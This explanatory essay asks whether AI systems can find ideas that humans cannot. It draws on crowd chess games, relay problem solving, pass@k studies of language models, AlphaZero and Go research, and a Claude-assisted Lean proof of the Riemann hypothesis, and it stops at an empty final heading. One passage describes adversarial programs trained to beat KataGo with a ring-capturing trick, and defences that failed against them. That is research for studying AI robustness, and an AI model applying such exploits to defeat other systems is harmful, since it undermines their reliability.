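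Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In what he calls the systems reply, critics say he is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Defenders of the virtual mind reply say his head would then contain two minds, only one of which would know Chinese.

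Most participants in this dispute, including Searle and the defenders of both replies, agree that the man following the rules doesn't understand Chinese, but they disagree about whether anything else does. Similarly, a billion clerks running a superhuman program could write down a brilliant idea that none of them had thought of. If the systems reply is right, the clerks would also together form a superhuman mind, separate from their own minds. People who can execute any program can therefore produce the output of any computable mind, but this doesn't show that they could understand it.

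### Ideas too large to hold in mind

The most concrete reason to think that people might fail to understand something is that working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment, is small. *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures*, a psychological analysis of slide shows, puts the limit at about four units. Each unit can contain four more, so people can hold more material when it is well organised.

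People can relate only a few things to one another in a single step. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Working out that A is larger than C because A is larger than B and B is larger than C requires relating three. Four things form six pairs and ten form 45, so a problem in which everything affects everything else soon becomes too hard to handle in a single step as it grows.

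*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people can work around the limit. They can split a task into parts and deal with them in turn, or they can group several things into one. Velocity, for example, relates distance to time, but a driver can treat it as the position of a pointer on a dial. Grouping temporarily hides the relations inside the group, so the driver can't tell from the pointer's position how velocity would change if the same distance took longer. A person can unpack the group again, but then has less mental capacity for everything else.

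With paper, a person can solve ten equations with ten unknowns by eliminating one unknown at a time, and no single step is hard. Every computation breaks down into steps that a clerk can carry out, but following every step does not guarantee understanding. A mind that could relate ten things at once might see why a result is true when people could only check that it is true.

It is unclear whether people would be unable to understand such a result or would only take longer to understand it. Holding four things in mind rather than two may be part of what separates an adult's reasoning from a toddler's, which suggests that a few more would matter. But toddlers also lack language, knowledge and the habit of taking notes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory. I expect the limit to matter more for finding an idea than for following it, because a good teacher can choose the groups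 in advance, while a discoverer has to guess them.

### Truths that human minds might be closed to

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some problems are permanently beyond human minds. His main example is how a brain gives rise to consciousness, and he suspects the same of free will, personal identity and meaning. He thinks these problems have natural solutions, but that people cannot form the concepts involved. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat cannot learn a maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long it practises. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expects there are things they cannot learn either.

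One common objection is that the rat can't ask what the rule of the maze is, while people can state the problem of consciousness and argue about it. This is a real difference, but a question can be much easier to state than to answer, and people would never notice the questions they couldn't state. Another objection is that a long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it is insoluble. Life once seemed as mysterious as consciousness does now, until biochemistry explained much of it. It is also unclear whether the limits of a single brain apply to people who have writing, mathematics and one another's help.

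Deutsch objects that anyone who claims a problem is insoluble needs to explain why, since otherwise the claim could be made about any problem. Turing and Church gave such an explanation for their problem in logic, and McGinn's critics doubt that he has one for consciousness. Deutsch adds that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, people could still name it and study its properties. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that people can't solve a particular problem, but it doesn't show that they can solve every problem. Deutsch concedes to Patel that no experiment could refute his own view.

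Even if McGinn is right that some problems are closed to humans, it doesn't follow that a superior mind could solve them, because they might be closed to every mind. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that no amount of extra hardware would help us understand it. This is possible, but nobody has an example of such an idea.

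### Which readings survive

People who wrote out every possible book would still have to recognise the right one. A mechanical check does this for formal proofs, so the in-principle reading fails for them. Plans for acting in the world can't be checked this way, but people with unlimited time and materials could try them out. That would leave only ideas that people couldn't recognise as good even after watching them work, and those belong under the comprehension reading.

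Universality doesn't refute the practical reading. Deutsch himself says people couldn't solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. A machine with a better method or far more computing power might solve some of them this year. But its success would count as a difference in quality only if it depended on more than speed.

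It is still an open question whether some ideas are beyond human comprehension. A proof that nobody has read is not evidence that such ideas exist, because people might understand it if they tried. Even if willing students failed to understand an idea after years of patient teaching, it would be hard to tell whether the idea was beyond human minds or whether nobody had yet found a good way to explain it.

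## Many people, or many attempts, against one stronger thinker

An idea that one person would almost certainly miss may be easy for a large group, because the group makes so many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with chance *p*, the chance that *N* independent attempts include at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 1 in 100, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of five hundred succeeds more than 99% of the time. The first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average.

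Human attempts are rarely independent, because people who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. If everybody shares a wrong assumption, the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds may be zero for all of them, and adding more people won't help. A success among many failures is also useless unless somebody can identify it.

How much this matters depends on how early people can tell they are making progress. Suppose an idea needs six steps, and a person has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one. If nobody can tell whether a step is right until all six are in place, each attempt has to get all six right together, so people need about a trillion attempts. If they can check each step and hand it on, they need about 100 attempts per step, or 600 in all.

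At an hour per attempt, ten people could make the 600 attempts in less than two weeks. The tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's comparison group could make fewer than a billion attempts in their ten years, so without checks they would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the idea.

Suppose a stronger thinker finds each step half the time, making it 50 times as likely as a person to find any single step. The table shows how many attempts a person and the stronger thinker would each need on average, and how many people working in parallel it would take to match the stronger thinker.

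| When progress can be checked | Attempts by people | Attempts by the stronger thinker | People needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1 trillion | 64 | 16 billion |
| Halfway and at the end | 2 million | 16 | 125,000 |
| After every step | 600 | 12 | 50 |

A small office can replace the stronger thinker if there are checks after every step, but without those checks even the whole population of the world could not, although the thinker's advantage at each step is the same. A moderate advantage at each step can therefore look like a difference in kind if the task has many steps and gives little sign of progress.

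Real research usually falls in between. A mathematician can check that each line of a proof is correct, but a correct line may still lead nowhere, and it can take years to find that out.

### One chess player against a crowd

Chess has had some public contests between one very strong player and thousands of weaker ones. Chess organisations measure playing strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores against each other, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is *D* points ahead has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 0.64 for a lead of 100 points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.91 for 400. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, because only the differences matter.

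Magnus Carlsen's chess rating reached 2882 in 2014, the highest ever, according to FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025). A strong amateur rated 800 points lower should score about one point in a hundred games against him. If a thousand such amateurs each played him once, they could expect about ten points between them. But a crowd playing a single game together has to agree on each move before it knows which member would do best, so a member who sees the best move helps only if enough of the others recognise it.

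In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. The team had a day for each move and played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft, the host, recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves, and anybody could debate the moves on a public forum. A group of Russian grandmasters posted its own analysis, and members of the team used chess programs throughout. Kasparov, who also had advisers, won in 62 moves over four months and said he had spent more time on this game than on any other.

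Much of the team's strength came from its organisation. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd that simply voted. In 1999 Irina Krush, one of the four young advisers, kept a record of the forum's suggestions and the replies that refuted them, so people could build on one another's work. On move 10 she proposed a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it won 53% of the vote after she persuaded another adviser to support it. The team then followed her recommendations on every move up to the 50th. This resembles the case in which people check each step and pass it on.

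Computer analysis later proved that the game was still a draw after move 50. The team made its losing mistake on move 54, again on Krush's recommendation, in a type of endgame that the programs of the time handled badly. The result is a poor measure of what a large group can do against one stronger player. Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading the team's forum, which gave him an unfair advantage, but the team also had help from grandmasters and computers that an ordinary crowd would lack.

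Carlsen played a similar game in 2025 against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com. The starting position was partly random, so nobody could rely on memorised openings. LatestLY's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw* reports that each side had 24 hours per move, the crowd voted on its moves, and Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves.

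Five coaches, all titled players, advised the crowd. The organiser's report, TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, doesn't mention a rule about chess programs, and people voting from home could easily have used one of these programs. Most probably did not. On move 5, 35% of the votes went to a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, only 700 votes short of being chosen. Any modern program would have shown that it was a mistake.

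The crowd cast 508,000 votes in all, or about 16,000 per move. If one voter in a thousand had seen a brilliant move, it would have received 16 votes and lost by thousands, unless those 16 people had convinced the rest. Voting filters out unusual insights along with unusual mistakes. This fits Carlsen's view that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess" without choosing the most enterprising moves.

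The crowd's best move, its 12th, may have been partly luck. TarjeiJS reports that Carlsen was pleased when he first saw it and only later realised it was good, while one of the coaches says the move demoralised the team.

A single draw is also weak evidence of strength. A player rated 400 points below Carlsen could match the expected score by drawing about 18% of games and losing the rest. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, mentions two crowds that lost, one of about 70,000 people to the former world champion Viswanathan Anand in 2024 and one of Norwegians to Carlsen in 2014. These games suggest that a well-advised crowd can sometimes match the best human player, but they don't show how it would do against something far stronger than any human, such as the program AlphaZero.

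### Ten minutes each

The six-step calculation also assumes that nothing is lost when one person hands a step to the next. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up difficult thinking, tested this with a web app in which people took turns on the same problem. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the app set a strict time limit for each person but otherwise let people divide the work as they liked.

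In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment run from September to November 2018. In it, 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that required a computer program, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each person had ten minutes, then passed the code and a document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem before. A website could check the final answer but not the steps towards it.

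The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. So the groups spent roughly as much time per problem as one person would have needed, and solved a tenth of the problems. This comparison is rough, because they divided their time very unevenly and more than five people worked on only 25 of the problems. Goldhaber and Evans also point out that the programmers were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice.

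The longest chain shows how adding people can fail to help. In it, 41 people worked on one problem for nearly seven hours in total and made real progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that. One participant recalled that reading ten pages of notes sometimes took a whole turn. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

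If understanding the work so far takes longer than a ten-minute turn, adding people achieves little, because each person's turn ends before they can contribute anything. A single person with the same total time would have to understand the work only once. Real research groups have far longer than ten minutes, but people retire and die, and learning a field takes up part of every career. A mind that never had to hand over its work would have an advantage that adding people could not easily offset.

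### Many samples from a weaker model

Language models allow a more direct test of whether many attempts can replace ability, because researchers can ask one model the same question hundreds of times. The answers differ because word selection is partly random. In a measure called pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of *k* answers passes a check. This measure favors repeated attempts because it assumes that someone can always pick out a successful answer.

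Researchers often compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, which is further training that makes an answer more likely if it is correct. The model usually does much better on its first try after this training. If the original model catches up when it gets more tries, the training has mainly made good answers more frequent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few tries, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the success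 rate on the first try from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries.

Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that an original model had rarely got right, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They got a different result with a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. The trained model stayed well ahead of the original even when both had many tries, so learning from a stronger model could supply something that extra attempts did not.

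Some newer studies agree that extra tries can replace much of this training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original version of a small model could solve, within 64 tries, all 29 problems that the model had got right only after training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their originals on physics and mathematics. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores. Yang counted a problem as beyond the original model after only eight wrong answers, which could overstate the benefit of training. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as newly solvable after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

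Other researchers claim that training can create new abilities. *ProRL* (2025) argues that much longer training lets a model solve problems that the original model misses even with many tries, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found that its gain on physics came mainly from finishing answers within the length limit.

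Abdulsalam and colleagues have stronger evidence of their own, from a task simple enough for them to check every step. They taught a small model rules for replacing a short string of letters with a single letter, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter. Applying the rules one at a time, the harder problems needed more steps than the length limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, the model before this training solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16. It had learned to combine several steps into one valid step. A larger language model did something similar when simplifying logical circuits. With 16 tries per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of difficulty, while its starting version rarely succeeded even with 1,024.

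The length limit works like the ten minutes in the relay. The original could perhaps have solved the problems in ordinary steps if it had more room, but within a fixed length it could not make up for its longer route with extra tries. People with limited working memory may be in a similar position when they have to work through several steps that an expert can treat as one.

The gap sometimes persists on more practical tasks too. *AuXSpec* (2026) tests models on writing precise descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 tries, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. But the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 tries, so more tries might have narrowed it further. In *KARL*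 (2026), a model trained to search for information did better with two tries than the original model did with 16, though 16 is few by the standards of this research.

The six-step problem also arises in reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that if every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it because there is no success to reinforce. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by half a percentage point on average. When they first added a few worked solutions to problems near the edge of the model's ability, the share rose to 9.8 points above the original model's. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models which could carry out every step reliably sometimes failed to learn how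 to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution. Modest training on combinations was enough for them to start learning.

Averages can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during training, a model became able to solve some problems it had missed in all 256 tries, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right about the same model.

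No finite number of failed tries can show that a model could never solve a problem. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per try would still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so these experiments test only the practical reading of "could not find it". They also mostly use small, openly available models, and the results may not hold for the leading systems. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that differences between the most advanced models often become clearer when each gets more computing power, which would be surprising if extra attempts always let the weaker model catch up.

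### Work that must be done in order

Even when people can check every step, they can't always share out the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence and *N* workers can share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of:

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 100 workers are about 17 times as fast as one, and a million workers are still slightly less than 20 times as fast. A project that would take one person 100 years would still take at least five, however many people joined. The clerks who ran a language model by hand faced the same limit, since most of them sat idle waiting for earlier results.

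Suppose the people in the six-step example work in rounds, and each person makes one attempt at the current step per round. A hundred people would need between nine and ten rounds on average. A million people would almost certainly need six, and adding more people couldn't reduce that number, because each step builds on the one before.

Faster thinking helps where adding people doesn't, because it shortens each round of work. But it can't shorten the experiments. If waiting for them takes up 5% of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish only 20 times faster. A better thinker might avoid some of the waiting, for example by settling a question with one experiment where others would have run five in a row.

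## What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The comprehension reading requires an idea that people fail to understand even with patient teaching. Board games are a good place to look for one, because the best programs play far better than any human and people can test a program's moves by playing them out. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is especially useful because it learned without seeing any human games.

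AlphaZero starts with the rules and an untrained neural network. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores the most promising continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

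*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although a player that learned like this could have turned out entirely foreign to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess network, of grandmaster strength, and detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If a chess program has ideas that people lack, the deeper layers are the natural place to look for them.

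### Finding ideas that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched two late layers of AlphaZero's network for concepts. Each layer represents a chess position as a list of 16,384 numbers. One can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. The further a position lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

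To find a direction *v*, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines that it had also considered. The direction had to satisfy:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t), for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is its activity after *t* moves of a weaker one. At every move, the concept must be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the weaker one. For lines that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy it, so they looked for one with as few non-zero entries as possible, which is more likely to represent a single idea.

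The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. The researchers then applied two filters to the candidate ideas.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

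The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's own games, and again from the patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

An idea counts as novel here if it is missing from the games people have played, even if someone has thought of it. AlphaZero's games also differed only modestly from the human games overall. In one of the two layers, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

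### Teaching four champions

The students in the last stage were four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried to solve the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

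| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 points |

The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its listed gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 46%.

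In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

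The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell what the champions learned. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a strong player might simply start to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players this experienced. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, and if those players had improved as much, the particular concepts would have added nothing.

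The numbers are also small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would still be rises about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but eight rises and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

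### What the filters removed

The champions saw only ideas that another network had already learned from examples. The first filter would have removed any AlphaZero ideas that no student can learn this way. So the study can show that some of what AlphaZero knows is teachable, but not that all of it is.

The rejected candidates don't show that some ideas are incomprehensible to people either. Many were probably already known to people or fit only one position. The student network was also a weaker version of the teacher, and an idea that is hard for such a network may be easy for a person. The five concepts on which scores didn't improve show little about human limits, because the grandmasters had only four examples and a fixed amount of time rather than years of patient teaching.

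It is also unclear how well anybody understands the concepts the grandmasters did pick up. Schut and colleagues describe one as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. A grandmaster can see that each line of play works without being able to say what connects them, much like the person with ten equations who can check every step but never sees the whole at once. Even so, a player who finds the right move in a new position has learned something.

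### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine's unexpected idea comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, played Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to an opposing one. According to *what was so great about move 37*, the shape was familiar, but the stone was farther from the edge of the board than usual. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply and lost the game. He said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

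DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. That makes the move rare, but not beyond people. Among 10,000 players, somebody would probably play it, although that one vote would go unnoticed if the group voted on which move to play. Two games later, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win his only game of the match.

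Later analysis has supported move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later, freely available program, would have played the same move after one exchange of moves. In comments published by Google DeepMind (2017), the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that AlphaGo had made players feel freer and that no move seemed impossible any more.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

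Go offers far more data on human learning than four chess players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. A move loses one point for each percentage point it takes off the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's choice.

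The grades barely changed for 66 years, then rose by about 0.6 points per move after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Before then, moves that departed from every earlier recorded game had been about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones. These new moves improved by 0.5 points more than familiar moves did, which almost closed the gap.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, reads the same data as evidence that the programs have had minimal impact, in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Against an opponent who hadn't improved, the gains would raise a player's winning chances by about 18 percentage points by move 60, according to KataGo's estimates. The advantage would be worth less between two human players, because both would go on to make many more mistakes.

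*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes something close to a control group, Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also covers work by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), who analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. The quality of the moves stayed fairly flat until a free program came out in early 2017, almost a year after Lee's defeat, and then rose by about two points in less than two years. Players seem to have learned more from being able to analyse any position with a program than from watching AlphaGo's games.

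Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues left out the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendation improved too, and a memorised sequence would be no use there. Players could still have developed better instincts without having better reasons for their moves.

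Some professionals describe their learning in this way. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a forum post, quotes an MIT Technology Review report in which Kim, a top player, says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". The report adds that even the best players don't understand all of the programs' moves. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI. Yet in July 2026, the third move of a game against KataGo took him completely by surprise and made his preparation useless, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He lost despite starting with a two-stone advantage.

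*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this dependence rose towards the level in programs' games. The rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't have started it. People still make more mistakes as unsettled fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suspect that limited working memory is the reason, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, people can adopt a program's style without being able to manage all its consequences.

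Using more than 118,000 games of Go going back to 1600, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found only a modest, short-lived change in the first moves of professional games after superhuman programs arrived. No major new family of openings appeared. People seem to have found many good first moves by themselves and fallen behind later in the game, where there is much more to calculate. Ke Jie, then the world number one, took a harsher view of human play. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

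### Blind spots

People can also judge some Go positions better than much stronger programs can. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. Its best-known strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to escape.

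Strong amateurs can use the trick without a computer's help, and it works against other superhuman programs too. People had played against these programs for years without noticing the weakness, but they could understand and exploit it once a machine had found it. Similarly, the chimpanzees learned a solution to the puzzle box that they had failed to find themselves.

The weakness has been hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the same trick.

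## The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Chess and Go programs choose good moves without giving reasons, so people have to judge the moves by their results. In mathematics, a program can write out a complete argument that other programs can check. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Within a day, other people had used computers to confirm that the proof was correct, although nobody yet understood it.

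The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers and follow no obvious pattern, but a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis means that the true count is never far from the estimate, as Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the usual formula is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error there must be less than about 1.1 million.

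Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For ordinary numbers, this sum is finite only when *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function has what mathematicians call trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). A nontrivial zero with a different real part would allow larger errors in the count of primes.

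### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released his proof without a paper, as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The code also proves a more general hypothesis, which implies, for example, that primes are spread very evenly over the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

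Code that Lean accepts might still not prove the Riemann hypothesis, either because somebody has changed a definition or because the code exploits an error in Lean itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both problems. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

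Alpöge's announcement is the source of the often repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version of the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge called the figure a joke three days later, and that the real figure is about 60,000. Alpöge admitted letting the text grow because he found big numbers funny, and he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

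He was proved right on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of 76,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it. The original was therefore more than 50 times longer than it needed to be. Even the compact edition has to prove published theorems that an ordinary paper could cite in one line, because a Lean proof that relies only on Mathlib must prove any theorem it uses that Mathlib lacks.

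### How Alpöge and Claude found it

In August, Claude tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a related partial result. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), starts on 6 October with a result OpenAI had just announced and ends on 16 November.

The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the task is to show that an equation has few solutions. In outline, one constructs a polynomial of degree *d* that is zero at every solution, and arranges for each of these zeros to count *m* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted in this way, so the number of solutions *N* satisfies:

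N ≤ d/m

The limit gets tighter as *m* grows relative to *d*. A zero counts several times if the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear how to extend the argument to them.

Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeated zeros with theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, each taking the place of one repetition, so primes up to a million need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge said this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most. He had chosen the general approach himself by combining two ideas that worked in an easier setting, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

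### Could people have found it?

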